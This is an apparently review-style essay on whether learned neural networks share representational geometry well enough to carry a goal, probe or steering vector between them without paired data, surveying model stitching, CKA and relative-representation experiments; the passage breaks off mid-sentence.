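# Convergent Representations as Grounds for Structure-Only Alignment of Learned Models

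## What does it mean to carry a goal between models by structure alone?

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples and turns every input into numbers. Two networks that learn separately turn the same input into different numbers, even when they learn from the same examples. But the pattern among the numbers is often similar, with inputs that lie close together in one network tending to lie close together in the other. If the patterns match well enough, it might be possible to line them up and work out which numbers in the two networks represent the same thing, without anyone supplying a list of matches.

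People who want an AI system to pursue a goal have to write it in terms that they, or a model they have examined, already use. The system that acts on the goal plans in its own terms, which it learned in training. Structure-only alignment is the proposal to translate the goal from one set of terms to the other using only the internal geometry of the two models. Here, "alignment" means matching two spaces. Such a matching might serve the larger project of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

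### Representations and their geometry

A network's representation of an input is the vector of numbers it computes for that input at a given layer. The space containing these vectors is the model's embedding space. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) illustrates the idea with three words. The vectors for "cat" and "kitten" point in similar directions, and the vector for "truck" points in a different direction. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but a toy model with only two might put cat at (3, 1), kitten at (2, 1) and truck at (−1, 3).

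Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. It is their dot product (multiply the matching coordinates and add) divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The value runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction. Cat and kitten score 7/√50, about 0.99. Cat and truck score 0, because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0.

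Repeating this for every pair of inputs gives a table, the model's similarity structure. If the entries are plain dot products, the table is the Gram matrix. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call the function that computes the entries a kernel and characterise a representation by it. The toy model's table has 7 for cat and kitten, 0 for cat and truck, and 1 for kitten and truck, plus each word's product with itself.

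An orthogonal map is a rotation or reflection, which leaves all distances and angles unchanged. Rotating the toy space anticlockwise by 90 degrees sends (x, y) to (−y, x). Cat moves to (−1, 3), kitten to (−1, 2) and truck to (−3, −1), and the dot products in the table are still 7, 0 and 1. But cat is now where truck was, so anyone who compared coordinates across the two spaces would find a cosine similarity of 1 between one model's cat and the other model's truck, and conclude that they were the same thing.

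In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained the same small network several times on images of handwritten digits, compressing each image to two numbers so that the whole space could be plotted in two dimensions. The layouts differed from run to run, but the distances between images stayed approximately the same. Cosine similarity suits this comparison because it ignores rotations, reflections and changes of scale. It is affected when all the points shift together, so the comparison works best when the networks centre their representations. Ramidi and Scharp conclude that the information about an item lies in its relations to all the other vectors and not in its absolute direction. That seems right for repeated trainings of one network, but how far it holds between networks of different design is an empirical question.

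Paired data are inputs whose representations in two models are known to correspond. Both models may have processed the same input, such as a sentence given to two language models, or matched inputs, such as a photograph given to a vision model and its caption given to a language model. Pairs make an orthogonal map easy to find. In the toy case, knowing the position of "cat" in both spaces leaves one rotation and one reflection as candidates, and knowing the position of "kitten" as well eliminates the reflection. Pairs are very easy to obtain for two language models that anyone can run, since both can read the same text. Aligning models without pairs is worthwhile only when pairs are missing, for instance when one model is inaccessible and only its vectors are available, or when a model has learned concepts for which people have no examples.

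### A goal written for another model

An agent's goal is defined in terms of its model of the world. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay from a research fellowship, gives the example of an agent that maximises the number of paperclips, which needs a world model with paperclips in it. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) calls this model the agent's ontology and gives an early formal statement of what goes wrong when it changes. Suppose programmers give an agent that uses classical physics the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, its old goal no longer ranks the states in its new model.

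In de Blanc's notation, the goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to each state of the old ontology O₀. He looks for a map φ from the new ontology O₁ back to the old one. The translated goal is then U∘φ, which gives each new state the utility of the old state it corresponds to. Where no single old state fits, φ can map a new state to a probability distribution over several old states.

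De Blanc's method chose maps in both directions between the two models to match their dynamics, so that either model could replace the other in predicting the result of any action. It also matched their outputs, so that corresponding states gave nearly the same probability for each sensor reading.

De Blanc's test case is a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four positions, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then learns that there are five. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found several local optima. In the best of them, φ mapped each end of the new corridor to the matching end of the old one and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle positions. The translated goal gave utility 1 to the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, which is what most people would want. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and computationally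 intractable for large ontologies, and offered it as a starting point.

De Blanc wanted φ to depend on the structure of the models and not on how anyone labels their states. But both models use the same symbols for actions and sensor readings, so "move left" and "right-hand end" are already matched between them. Without those shared symbols, the corridor would be indistinguishable from its mirror image. A map that swaps left and right throughout would then fit equally well, but it would send the agent to the wrong end.

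Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, faced the same difficulty from the designer's side. To stop agents from tampering with their own observations to get a high score, he proposed computing an agent's utility from the world model it learns. The designer can't see that model when building the agent, so has to write specifications (text descriptions, images, sounds) for the agent to match to structures in the model later. Hibbard conceded that the specifications may match nothing. The natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that very different learners converge on the same basic concepts, addresses whether a learned model contains counterparts for human concepts at all.

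A capable system may understand in detail what its designers meant and still act on a crude score. The forum post *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation*, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, explains that the function that scores outcomes is separate from the model that the score helps to train. The system's understanding therefore has no effect on the score unless somebody connects the two, which is the translation problem again.

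### What structure-only alignment would supply

Structure-only alignment means using only the internal geometry of two spaces, without paired data, labels or rewards, to find which points or directions in one stand for the same things as those in the other. The idea is older than modern neural networks. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, wanted to be able to say that two people share a concept of mushrooms even if one thinks mushrooms grow from seeds and the other thinks they grow from spores. Their algorithm matched concepts across two systems using only the similarities within each. In their simulations, adding information from outside the two systems helped a great deal, which suggests that internal relations alone may be limited. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of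 Embeddings*, reported translating text embeddings between models without any paired data.

The goal content to carry between models is whatever determines which outcomes count as better, expressed in a model's representations. In the simplest case, it is a single vector w, and an outcome with representation x scores w·x. The translated vector could be used for three different purposes.

A transferred goal could serve as a reward, the score that a new system learns to maximise. *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* considers a design in which engineers add a layer to a pretrained text encoder, tune it on examples of what they want and give the result to an agent as its goal. This is the most demanding use, because training pushes the agent towards whatever scores highest, including any outcome that scores high by mistake.

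The carried goal could serve as a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off a model's representations, for example to warn an overseer that a plan involves deception. Errors in the probe would lead to missed warnings or false alarms, but the monitored system is not optimized to exploit them unless someone trains it against the probe.

It could also serve as a steering vector, a direction that engineers add to a model's activations (the numbers it is computing at that moment) to change its behaviour. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes work in which researchers located dimensions related to honesty and manipulated them to make honest behaviour more likely. A mistranslated steering vector moves the model along the wrong dimension, by an amount the engineer chooses.

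### A rotation in two dimensions

Suppose model A represents medical treatments by two numbers, the gain in the patient's health and the cost, both relative to some average. Surgery is at (4, 1), a long hospital stay at (1, 2) and no treatment at (−2, −1). The goal is health, so w = (1, 0), and the three options score 4, 1 and −2.

Model B has learned the same facts, but its space is A's after a 90-degree anticlockwise rotation, R. In B, surgery is at (−1, 4), the hospital stay at (−2, 1) and no treatment at (1, −2). The goal vector has to be rotated too, giving Rw = (0, 1). The scores are again 4, 1 and −2, because a rotation preserves dot products: (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x for every x.

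Now suppose that someone has the wrong rotation. The table shows what happens in B for each of the four quarter-turns.

| Turn applied to w | Goal vector in B | Surgery | Hospital stay | No treatment | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° (correct) | (0, 1) | 4 | 1 | −2 | better health |
| 0° (w copied unchanged) | (1, 0) | −1 | −2 | 1 | lower cost |
| 180° | (−1, 0) | 1 | 2 | −1 | higher cost |
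| 270° | (0, −1) | −4 | −1 | 2 | worse health |

All four goal vectors have length 1, and each ranks every possible treatment without contradiction, so a system could optimise any of them. Inspecting a goal vector by itself would never reveal whether it came from a bad translation. Lower cost, for example, looks like a sensible goal. The only evidence against the wrong turns is the cloud of points. The three treatments lie unevenly enough that only the correct turn carries A's points onto B's. If the points had formed a square around the origin, all four turns would have fitted.

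Rotations are also an easy case because they transform steering vectors and scoring vectors in the same way. If B's space were instead a stretched copy of A's, with x in A becoming Mx in B for some invertible matrix M, a steering vector w would become Mw, but a reward or probe would need (M⁻¹)ᵀw to keep its scores. For example, if M doubles the first coordinate and w = (1, 1), the steering vector becomes (2, 1) and the scoring vector becomes (½, 1). The two formulas agree only when M is orthogonal, so for other maps "the translated goal direction" is ambiguous unless its use is specified.

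### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Evidence about shared structure can bear on any of three claims:

- **Similarity with known pairs.** When researchers know which inputs correspond, the two similarity structures agree closely.
- **Recovery without pairs.** A procedure that sees only the two unmatched sets of vectors can find the correct map.
- **Safe transfer.** A goal carried along the map still picks out the intended outcomes when a system optimises it.

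None of them implies the next. Most studies measure similarity using known pairs. Muttenthaler and colleagues observe that alignment studies typically present both systems with the same stimuli, and Huh and colleagues compare vision models with language models using Wikipedia images and their captions. Because the pairs are given in advance, a high score shows that the right correspondence fits well, but not whether a wrong one would fit better.

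The matching with the best structural agreement is sometimes wrong. *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (Roads and Love, 2019) took concepts that occur in both a body of text and a collection of images, and scored possible matchings by how well the two similarity tables agreed. Ten concepts allow 10!, or 3,628,800, one-to-one matchings, of which one is correct. With ten concepts, a matching's score correlated only weakly with its accuracy (0.16). With 300, the correlation rose to 0.98, which is encouraging for large systems. But Roads and Love also found incorrect matchings that score higher than the correct one, which they call misleading mappings. A search for the best score will choose these over the correct matching when it finds them.

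A goal can still be unsafe to optimise after the map is recovered. In the treatment example, if the recovered rotation is 95 degrees instead of 90, the translated goal has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with the correct one and ranks the three treatments in the right order. But in A's terms it is about (0.996, 0.087), so it puts a small positive weight on cost. A treatment that does nothing for the patient and costs 100 scores 8.7, against 4.1 for surgery. The error would hardly affect a probe used only on ordinary treatments, but a system that searches all possible treatments for the highest score would find ones that score highly because they are expensive.

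*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that comparisons based on covariance, such as those behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, cannot determine whether a representation that responds to both diamonds and convincing glass stands for "diamond" or for "diamond or glass". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Greater accuracy would not remove it, because two models could share the ambiguity and still match perfectly.

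A goal surviving the map between two models also would not show that structure alone is enough to carry it, because the map might have been fitted with thousands of labelled pairs. That result would still be good news for AI safety.

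## Can part of one network be joined to part of another?

In model stitching, researchers join the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another. If the joined network still does its task, the late layers can evidently use what the other network's early layers produce. Researchers took the first successes as evidence that separately trained networks represent their inputs in much the same way. Later experiments made that interpretation hard to defend, because stitches also work between networks that rely on quite different information, and even on random noise.

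### Making a stitch

Call the network that supplies the early layers the sender, A, and the network that supplies the late layers the receiver, B. Write A≤ℓ for the sender's layers up to layer ℓ, and B>ℓ for the receiver's layers after it. For an input x, the stitched network computes

F(x) = B>ℓ( s( A≤ℓ(x) ) )

where s is a small new layer, the stitching layer. The experimenter freezes both halves, so that their weights cannot change, and trains only s.

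Suppose both networks classify pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes such as ship, truck, cat and dog. A training image passes through A's early layers, then s, then B's late layers, which output a probability for each class. The usual loss is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability of the right class falls, and gradient descent adjusts s to reduce it. After training on 50,000 of the images, the experimenter measures accuracy on the other 10,000 and compares it with B's own accuracy. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, call the difference the stitching penalty:

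penalty = min over s of L(B>ℓ ∘ s ∘ A≤ℓ) − L(B)

Here L is the loss or the error rate on the task. A penalty of 3% means that replacing B's early layers with A's lowers accuracy by three percentage points. If the penalty is zero or negative, B performs at least as well with A's layers as it did with its own.

The stitching layer has to be weak, because a powerful one could learn the task itself, regardless of what the sender supplied. Most researchers use an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. An image network's representation is usually a grid of vectors, and the same map applies to each one. For vectors of 64 numbers, the matrix has 4,096 entries. To check that their stitching layer was weak enough, Bansal and colleagues also used an untrained sender with random weights. The penalty was high, especially at late layers.

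### The first results

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2015). They joined halves of convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same small filters across the whole picture. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) reports that these hybrids were often nearly as accurate as the original networks. This could be true even when the early layers came from a network trained on a different task. For example, the object classifier AlexNet could use certain early layers from a network trained to recognise places.

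Bansal and colleagues described two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, each successful network has its own internals, incompatible with those of other networks. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, successful networks end up with roughly the same internals. Their experiments favoured the Anna Karenina scenario. On CIFAR-10, they trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, using six designs that ranged from small convolutional networks to a vision transformer. They could stitch the pairs at every layer they tried, and error rose by at most 3 percentage points. The result was similar when the two networks had no training images in common.

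They also stitched networks that had learned in different ways. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the senders had learned from unlabelled images and the receiver from labelled ones, and stitching them raised error by up to 5 points. Better senders could even improve a receiver. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of a network trained on 10,000.

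Csiszárik and colleagues, working independently in the same year, compared task-loss matching, the method described above, with direct matching, which finds the stitching layer without using the task. The experimenter runs the same images through both networks, puts the sender's vectors in the rows of a matrix X and the receiver's in the rows of Y, and chooses the matrix M that makes ‖XM − Y‖ as small as possible. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so it needs no labels and no gradual training.

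They used two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the ten-layer Tiny-10 and a ResNet-20, and an Inception V1 trained to recognise 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities. Task-loss matching was nearly perfect on ResNet-20. Its worst results came after the first convolutional layer, where the stitched network still reached 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching did considerably worse and failed completely at several layers. At later layers, however, an orthogonal map did as well as an unrestricted linear one.

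However, more than one good stitch can join the same two networks for the same task, so a stitch's success doesn't show that it is the only correspondence between them. Csiszárik and colleagues trained several stitches between the same two Tiny-10 networks from different random starting points, and kept those that reached at least 80% of the receiver's accuracy. At most layers, an average of two good stitches was also a good stitch. At the first three layers it often wasn't, which suggests that training had found substantially different maps that all worked.

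### Functional and representational agreement

Stitching measures functional agreement, which is whether one network's late layers can do their work with the other network's vectors. Similarity scores measure representational agreement, which is whether the two sets of vectors have the same geometry. A widely used score is centred kernel alignment (CKA). It compares the two networks' whole similarity structures for the same inputs and gives a number from 0 to 1. If X and Y hold the two networks' vectors, shifted so that each column averages zero, the linear version is

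CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Stitching can preserve accuracy even when CKA is low. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a trained ResNet to itself, starting with a stitching layer that changed nothing. They then trained the layer to lower the CKA between its output and the original vectors while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 with little change in accuracy, whereas ordinary stitches between separately trained ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92. Bansal and colleagues found a similar gap without trying to lower CKA. When they stitched a self-supervised network to a supervised one on CIFAR-10, the penalty never exceeded 3%, but CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer.

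It is also easy to produce representations that agree in geometry but not in function. Rotating all of a network's vectors leaves their CKA with the originals at exactly 1, but its late layers were trained on the unrotated vectors and will usually fail on the rotated ones. A stitching layer could undo the rotation, which is why high representational agreement does help a stitch. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) derives a limit on the extra error from stitching in terms of kernel alignment, which is CKA without the centring. For nonlinear late layers, the result assumes that a small change in their input can produce only a proportionately small change in their output. The result allows an inference from geometric agreement to a successful stitch, but the ResNet stitched to itself shows that a successful stitch does not imply geometric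 agreement.

### Stitches between layers that should not match

In an image classifier, the early layers are thought to detect general features such as curves, and the last layers to group images by class. If stitching measures similarity, a layer should stitch well to its counterpart and perhaps to its neighbours, and badly to distant layers.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, tested this with 16 small ResNets of ten to eighteen layers, all trained on CIFAR-10 to more than 90% accuracy. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs, joining every block of the sender to every block of the receiver. Stitches worked whenever the sender's layer came at the same relative depth as the receiver's or later, however far apart the two were. For example, the output of one network's last block could replace the output of another's first block. Stitches with untrained networks mostly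 failed, so the stitching layer was not solving the task alone.

One innocent explanation is that a late layer still contains the information about an image's class, which is all the receiver needs to classify it. Hernandez and colleagues leaned towards a different explanation, which they called hacking, in which the stitch produces vectors unlike any the receiver normally computes but that still happen to trigger the right answers. To test this, they trained a second set of stitches to imitate the receiver's normal vectors. The ordinary stitches' outputs were usually further from those vectors than the imitating stitches' outputs were, but the gap was smaller and less consistent than the researchers had hoped, and they left the question open.

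Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, applied two tests to stitching that any similarity measure should pass. Within one network, each layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer. Between two networks of the same design, each layer should be most similar to its counterpart. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of layers matched correctly under each measure. For direct matching, it includes both the accuracy of the stitched network and the remaining distance between the matched vectors.

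| Measure | ResNet-18, same network | ViT-Ti, same network | ResNet-18, two networks | ViT-Ti, two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
| Random guessing | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

Within a single network, task-loss matching often rated a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. Between two transformers, it did little better than guessing. The single-network failure is especially informative because Balogh and Jelasity started each stitch from the direct-matching solution. When a layer is stitched to itself, that solution is the identity map, a perfect match. Training for task performance then moved the stitch away from it.

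They also found strong evidence for hacking. For each layer, they trained a detector to tell the receiver's normal vectors from vectors produced by unrelated images, then ran it on the stitches' output. In most cases the detector completely separated the stitched vectors from the normal ones, even though the stitched network remained highly accurate. With direct matching, by contrast, the vectors fell within the normal range when accuracy was high. On this evidence, direct matching is the more trustworthy kind of stitch, though every measure in the table did poorly at matching layers between two transformers.

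### Networks that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, asked whether stitching can distinguish two networks that solve a task by different means. They added coloured backgrounds to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so that every 0 was on red, every 1 on green, and so on. A network can classify these images by shape or colour. They trained one ResNet-18 on digits with random background colours, which forced it to use shape, and another on images where only the colour predicted the label. Then they trained a stitch between the two on images where shape and colour agreed. The colour network could be stitched into the shape network at every layer, and the stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

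The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits altogether. They trained a sender on plain patches of colour and stitched it, using only such patches, into a network trained on ordinary greyscale digits. The stitched network scored 100% on the colour patches at every layer, while the receiver had scored 99.0% on its own digits. They then replaced the sender's representations with random vectors, one for each of the ten classes, and generated 6,000 noisy copies of each, which also stitched successfully.

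Suppose the sender's vectors form ten tight clusters with centres m₁, …, m₁₀. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, ten random centres are almost certain to be linearly independent, so for any ten target points t₁, …, t₁₀ there is a matrix M with Mmᵢ = tᵢ for every i. The targets can be points that the receiver assigns to its ten classes, one per class, in any order. A stitch therefore exists for each of the 3,628,800 orders, and the labels used in training determine which one the experimenter gets.

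Stitching can succeed even when the representations being joined are different. Smith and colleagues stitched networks to themselves with the labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. The stitches succeeded, especially at later layers. A network that distinguishes 7s from 8s clearly represents them differently, but the usual standard would count those representations as compatible because the stitch succeeded.

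The argument applies most directly just before the final classification layer, where each image has a single vector. In earlier layers, one map has to work at every position in the grid, which leaves less freedom. The results on larger networks fit this. Smith and colleagues stitched a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet into one trained to recognise ten kinds of birdsong, pairing ten classes of photograph with the ten birds. The stitched network reached 88.4% accuracy when joined just before the final layer, compared with 78.0% for the birdsong network on its own recordings. It reached 15.4% when joined at the earliest layer they tried. Stitching clustered noise into an ImageNet network gave under 5% accuracy at the first two blocks and at least 96% from the third onwards, compared with 76% for the network itself on photographs.

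Some stitches failed throughout. A network trained on ImageNet pictures with altered textures, which has to rely on shape, never got above 49% accuracy when stitched into the standard ImageNet network. Smith and colleagues think stitching depends mainly on how well the sender's vectors are clustered, and they found that accuracy dropped as they made the noise clusters more diffuse. That would also explain why Bansal and colleagues' untrained senders failed, since their vectors presumably do not cluster neatly by class.

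The most striking of these tests depart from the original method, since they train the stitch on a task that the receiver never learned. The first colour experiment follows the original method but does not rule out leaked shape information. No single experiment answers both objections. But the linear algebra does not depend on the choice of task, and it is enough to show that successful stitching does not imply that the networks represent the same thing.

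The difference matters for a goal. Suppose a receiver scores medical treatments by health gain, and a sender represents only their cost, c. If every treatment in the training data happens to improve health by exactly twice its cost, the stitch s(c) = 2c gives the receiver the right number for all of them, and the penalty is zero. But the receiver would also give a score of 200 to a useless treatment that costs 100.

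### Stricter tests

One repair is to check what each network is insensitive to as well as what it responds to. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) do this in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. For each training image x, they start with random noise and adjust it until the sender's early layers give it almost the same vector as x. The resulting image x′ may look nothing like x. They then train the stitch on the x′ images, with the receiver's own response to x′ as the target, and test it on ordinary images.

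If the receiver also responds to x and x′ in the same way, the targets make sense and the stitch works on ordinary images. If the receiver relies on something that the sender ignores, its response to x′ will be meaningless, and the stitch will learn to produce the wrong outputs. The method has to use the receiver's responses as targets because training on class labels would not reveal this disagreement.

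Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four senders into the same CIFAR-10 classifier: the classifier itself, a copy trained from a different random start, a self-supervised network, and a network trained on images in which a coloured pixel revealed the class. Under standard stitching, all four agreed closely with the receiver at deep layers. Under the new method, the sender that relied on the pixel quickly fell to chance level. Agreement fell more sharply for each successive sender in the list, so even a different random start reduced it.

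Standard stitching had suggested that networks trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs with small changes designed to cause errors) were functionally similar to ordinary networks. The stricter test revealed differences between them, and agreement was closest when both networks were resistant. All these results are for image classifiers, and Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard for deciding which measure of functional similarity is right.

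Another repair addresses the fact that a stitch works in only one direction. As Grant (2025) observes in *Model Alignment Search*, a stitch only has to produce a few vectors that are good enough to trigger each behaviour, and it may build them from parts of the sending network's representation that the network itself never uses. His method learns a rotation for each network that gathers the information affecting its behaviour into a few coordinates. It then copies those coordinates from each network into the other and checks the resulting behaviour. In one task, a network reads a series of symbols and has to output the same number of responses. If the first network has counted five symbols and the second has counted two, copying the right coordinates from the first into the second should make the second respond five times. A successful swap comes much closer than a working stitch to showing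 that both networks represent a particular quantity. But the experimenter has to know which quantity to look for and what transferring it should do.

### Identical outputs from different internals

Networks that produce identical outputs may still differ internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) compares small networks that each draw a single picture, taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the others by gradient descent to reproduce the same pictures.

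The two kinds of network drew nearly the same images, but their hidden units were organised very differently. In the evolved networks, units tended to correspond to meaningful parts or regularities of the picture, such as its symmetry. In the trained networks, the same regularity was often split among unconnected units, and single units mixed unrelated features. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. They suggest that large models may have it too, but comparing networks that each draw one picture can't establish that. If they are right, a direction that represents a concept in one network may have no single counterpart in another network with the same behaviour.

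### What the stitch has to be given

A successful stitch shows only that, at the chosen layer and for the kind of data used, the sender's vectors contain enough information to separate the cases the receiver has to separate, and that a simple map can put that information into a form the receiver can use. With direct matching, it also shows that the mapped vectors resemble the ones the receiver normally works with. A failed stitch is harder to interpret, because training may have failed to find a map that exists.

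Every version also gets its correspondence from outside the two geometries. Direct matching uses paired data, because it runs the same inputs through both networks. Task-loss matching uses labels, or the receiver's own output for the same input, to specify what each of the sender's vectors should produce. In the noise experiment, the labels were the only connection between the two sides. Moschella and colleagues showed that networks can be stitched without training a new layer, but their method still needs examples shared by both networks. Fitted maps like these may also be able to carry probes or steering vectors from one model to another. Structure-only alignment would have to work out the right pairing of the ten clusters from their arrangement alone, which none of these methods does.

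## Can similarities to shared examples replace coordinates?

The methods above require fitting a new stitching layer for every pair of networks. Moschella and colleagues avoid this by choosing some inputs that both networks can process, called anchors, and describing every other input by its similarity to each anchor. If these similarities are nearly the same in both networks, an input gets nearly the same description from each, even though its coordinates differ. A component trained on these descriptions should then work with either network.

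### Describing an input by its anchors

Write E(x) for the vector that a network computes for an input x, and a₁, …, aₖ for the anchors. The relative representation of x is

r(x) = ( cos(E(x), E(a₁)), …, cos(E(x), E(aₖ)) )

It has one number per anchor, so two networks whose own vectors have different lengths still produce descriptions of the same length.

In this example, a network places an input at (3, 4) and three anchors at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−4, 3). The table shows what happens to the relative representation when the whole space changes.

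| Change to the space | Input | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Anchor 3 | Relative representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−4, 3) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| 90° anticlockwise turn, all lengths doubled | (−8, 6) | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | (−6, −8) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| First coordinate doubled | (6, 4) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (−8, 3) | (0.83, 0.55, −0.58) |

Rotating and enlarging the space leaves the description unchanged. The uneven stretch changes all three numbers, and the input is now most similar to the first anchor instead of the second. The method therefore depends on the assumption, which Moschella and colleagues state, that retraining a network changes its space only in ways that preserve angles.

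Cosine similarity also ignores vector length. In the earlier medical example, surgery at (4, 1) and a treatment at (40, 10) would have the same relative representation, although the second gives ten times the health gain at ten times the cost. A reward computed from relative representations would be the same for both.

### Exchanging parts without further training

To exchange parts between networks, an engineer trains a decoder, which turns representations into outputs, on relative representations from one network. The engineer then gives the decoder relative representations from another network, without further training. Moschella and colleagues call this zero-shot stitching.

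They first tried it on autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a vector and reconstruct the image from it. They trained each autoencoder five times, with 500 anchors and a different random start each time, then joined the encoder from one run to the decoder from another. The table gives the average squared error of the reconstructions.

| Images | Ordinary, own decoder | Ordinary, other run's decoder | Relative, own decoder | Relative, other run's decoder |
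|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.66 | 97.79 | 1.18 | 2.83 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1.57 | 120.54 | 3.59 | 6.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.94 | 86.74 | 2.83 | 5.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.13 | 97.17 | 3.50 | 18.03 |

In Moschella and colleagues' results, stitching with relative representations reduced the error by a factor of 5 to 35. They overstate this improvement as up to two orders of magnitude, but it is still large. Relative representations also made reconstruction somewhat worse when nothing was stitched.

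They repeated the experiment with variational autoencoders, which are trained so that almost every point in the space decodes to a realistic image. When they joined encoders and decoders from different runs of the ordinary version, the decoders produced realistic images of the wrong thing. An engineer who saw only the output could not tell that the two spaces did not match, just as a wrongly rotated goal vector looks like a valid goal.

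The method also worked across languages. Moschella and colleagues used four language models, each trained on a different language, to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. For anchors they used either machine-translated reviews or matching sentences from Wikipedia. They measured performance by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. With translated anchors, a classifier trained on English scored 90 on English reviews, 83 on Spanish, 78 on French and 66 on Japanese. Without anchors, it scored between 44 and 54 on the three other languages, about what guessing would give. Wikipedia anchors did worse than translated reviews on Spanish and French but about equally well on Japanese. So the anchors need not resemble the task's inputs, as long as both models can represent them well.

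Exchanging networks of different designs gave more mixed results. On a set of questions sorted by topic, classifiers scored 76 with another language model's relative representations, compared with 88 with their own model's and 21 when stitched without anchors. On images sorted into 20 broad categories, a classifier trained on one vision transformer (ViT-base) scored 92 with that encoder and 84 with a smaller one (ViT-small). On the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the scores were 79 and 48. The two networks seem to agree more on broad groupings than on fine distinctions.

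Retrieval is a harder test than classification because it requires finding the individual item, not just its class. Moschella and colleagues took about 20,000 English words from two sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, and described each word by its similarity to 300 anchor words. For each word, they ranked the words of the other set by the similarity of their descriptions and scored the result as one divided by the rank of the right word. The average score, called the mean reciprocal rank, is 1 when the right word always comes first. It was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other. With CIFAR-10 images and two vision transformers, it was only about 0.3, even though the two models' descriptions of the same image had an average cosine similarity of 0.97. The descriptions of different images must have been nearly as similar to each other, so a high average similarity is weak evidence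 that the right match can be found.

### The number and choice of anchors

Using too few anchors loses information. With the single anchor (1, 0), inputs at (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have the relative representation 0.6. This also happens in larger spaces whenever there are fewer anchors than dimensions, because some directions are at right angles to every anchor. RexNet, a convolutional network with 1,280-dimensional vectors, was the only image network with more dimensions than anchors, which may explain why classifiers trained on it lost the most when stitched to other encoders. Accuracy rose steadily when Moschella and colleagues added anchors while keeping an image encoder fixed. When they trained the encoder together with the relative representations, adding anchors did not always help, and some runs collapsed.

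The choice of anchors mattered less, as long as they were varied. In the word experiment, random anchors did about as well as anchors deliberately spread across the space. Drawing anchors only from the 1,000 most common words (after skipping the very most common ones) lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.94 to 0.84 in one direction. With images, spreading the anchors out raised the mean reciprocal rank from about 0.3 to almost 0.4.

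Uneven stretching was a more serious problem. In *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) tested the original method on four small language models with 3,300 simple English sentences generated from templates. They measured how often a sentence's nearest neighbour in another model was the same sentence. This top-1 accuracy was below 2% in 11 of the 12 pairings and 10% in the other.

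They made two changes. First, each anchor became a weighted average of many known inputs, with the same weights in every model, so that the peculiarities of single examples tended to cancel out. Second, they replaced cosine similarity with

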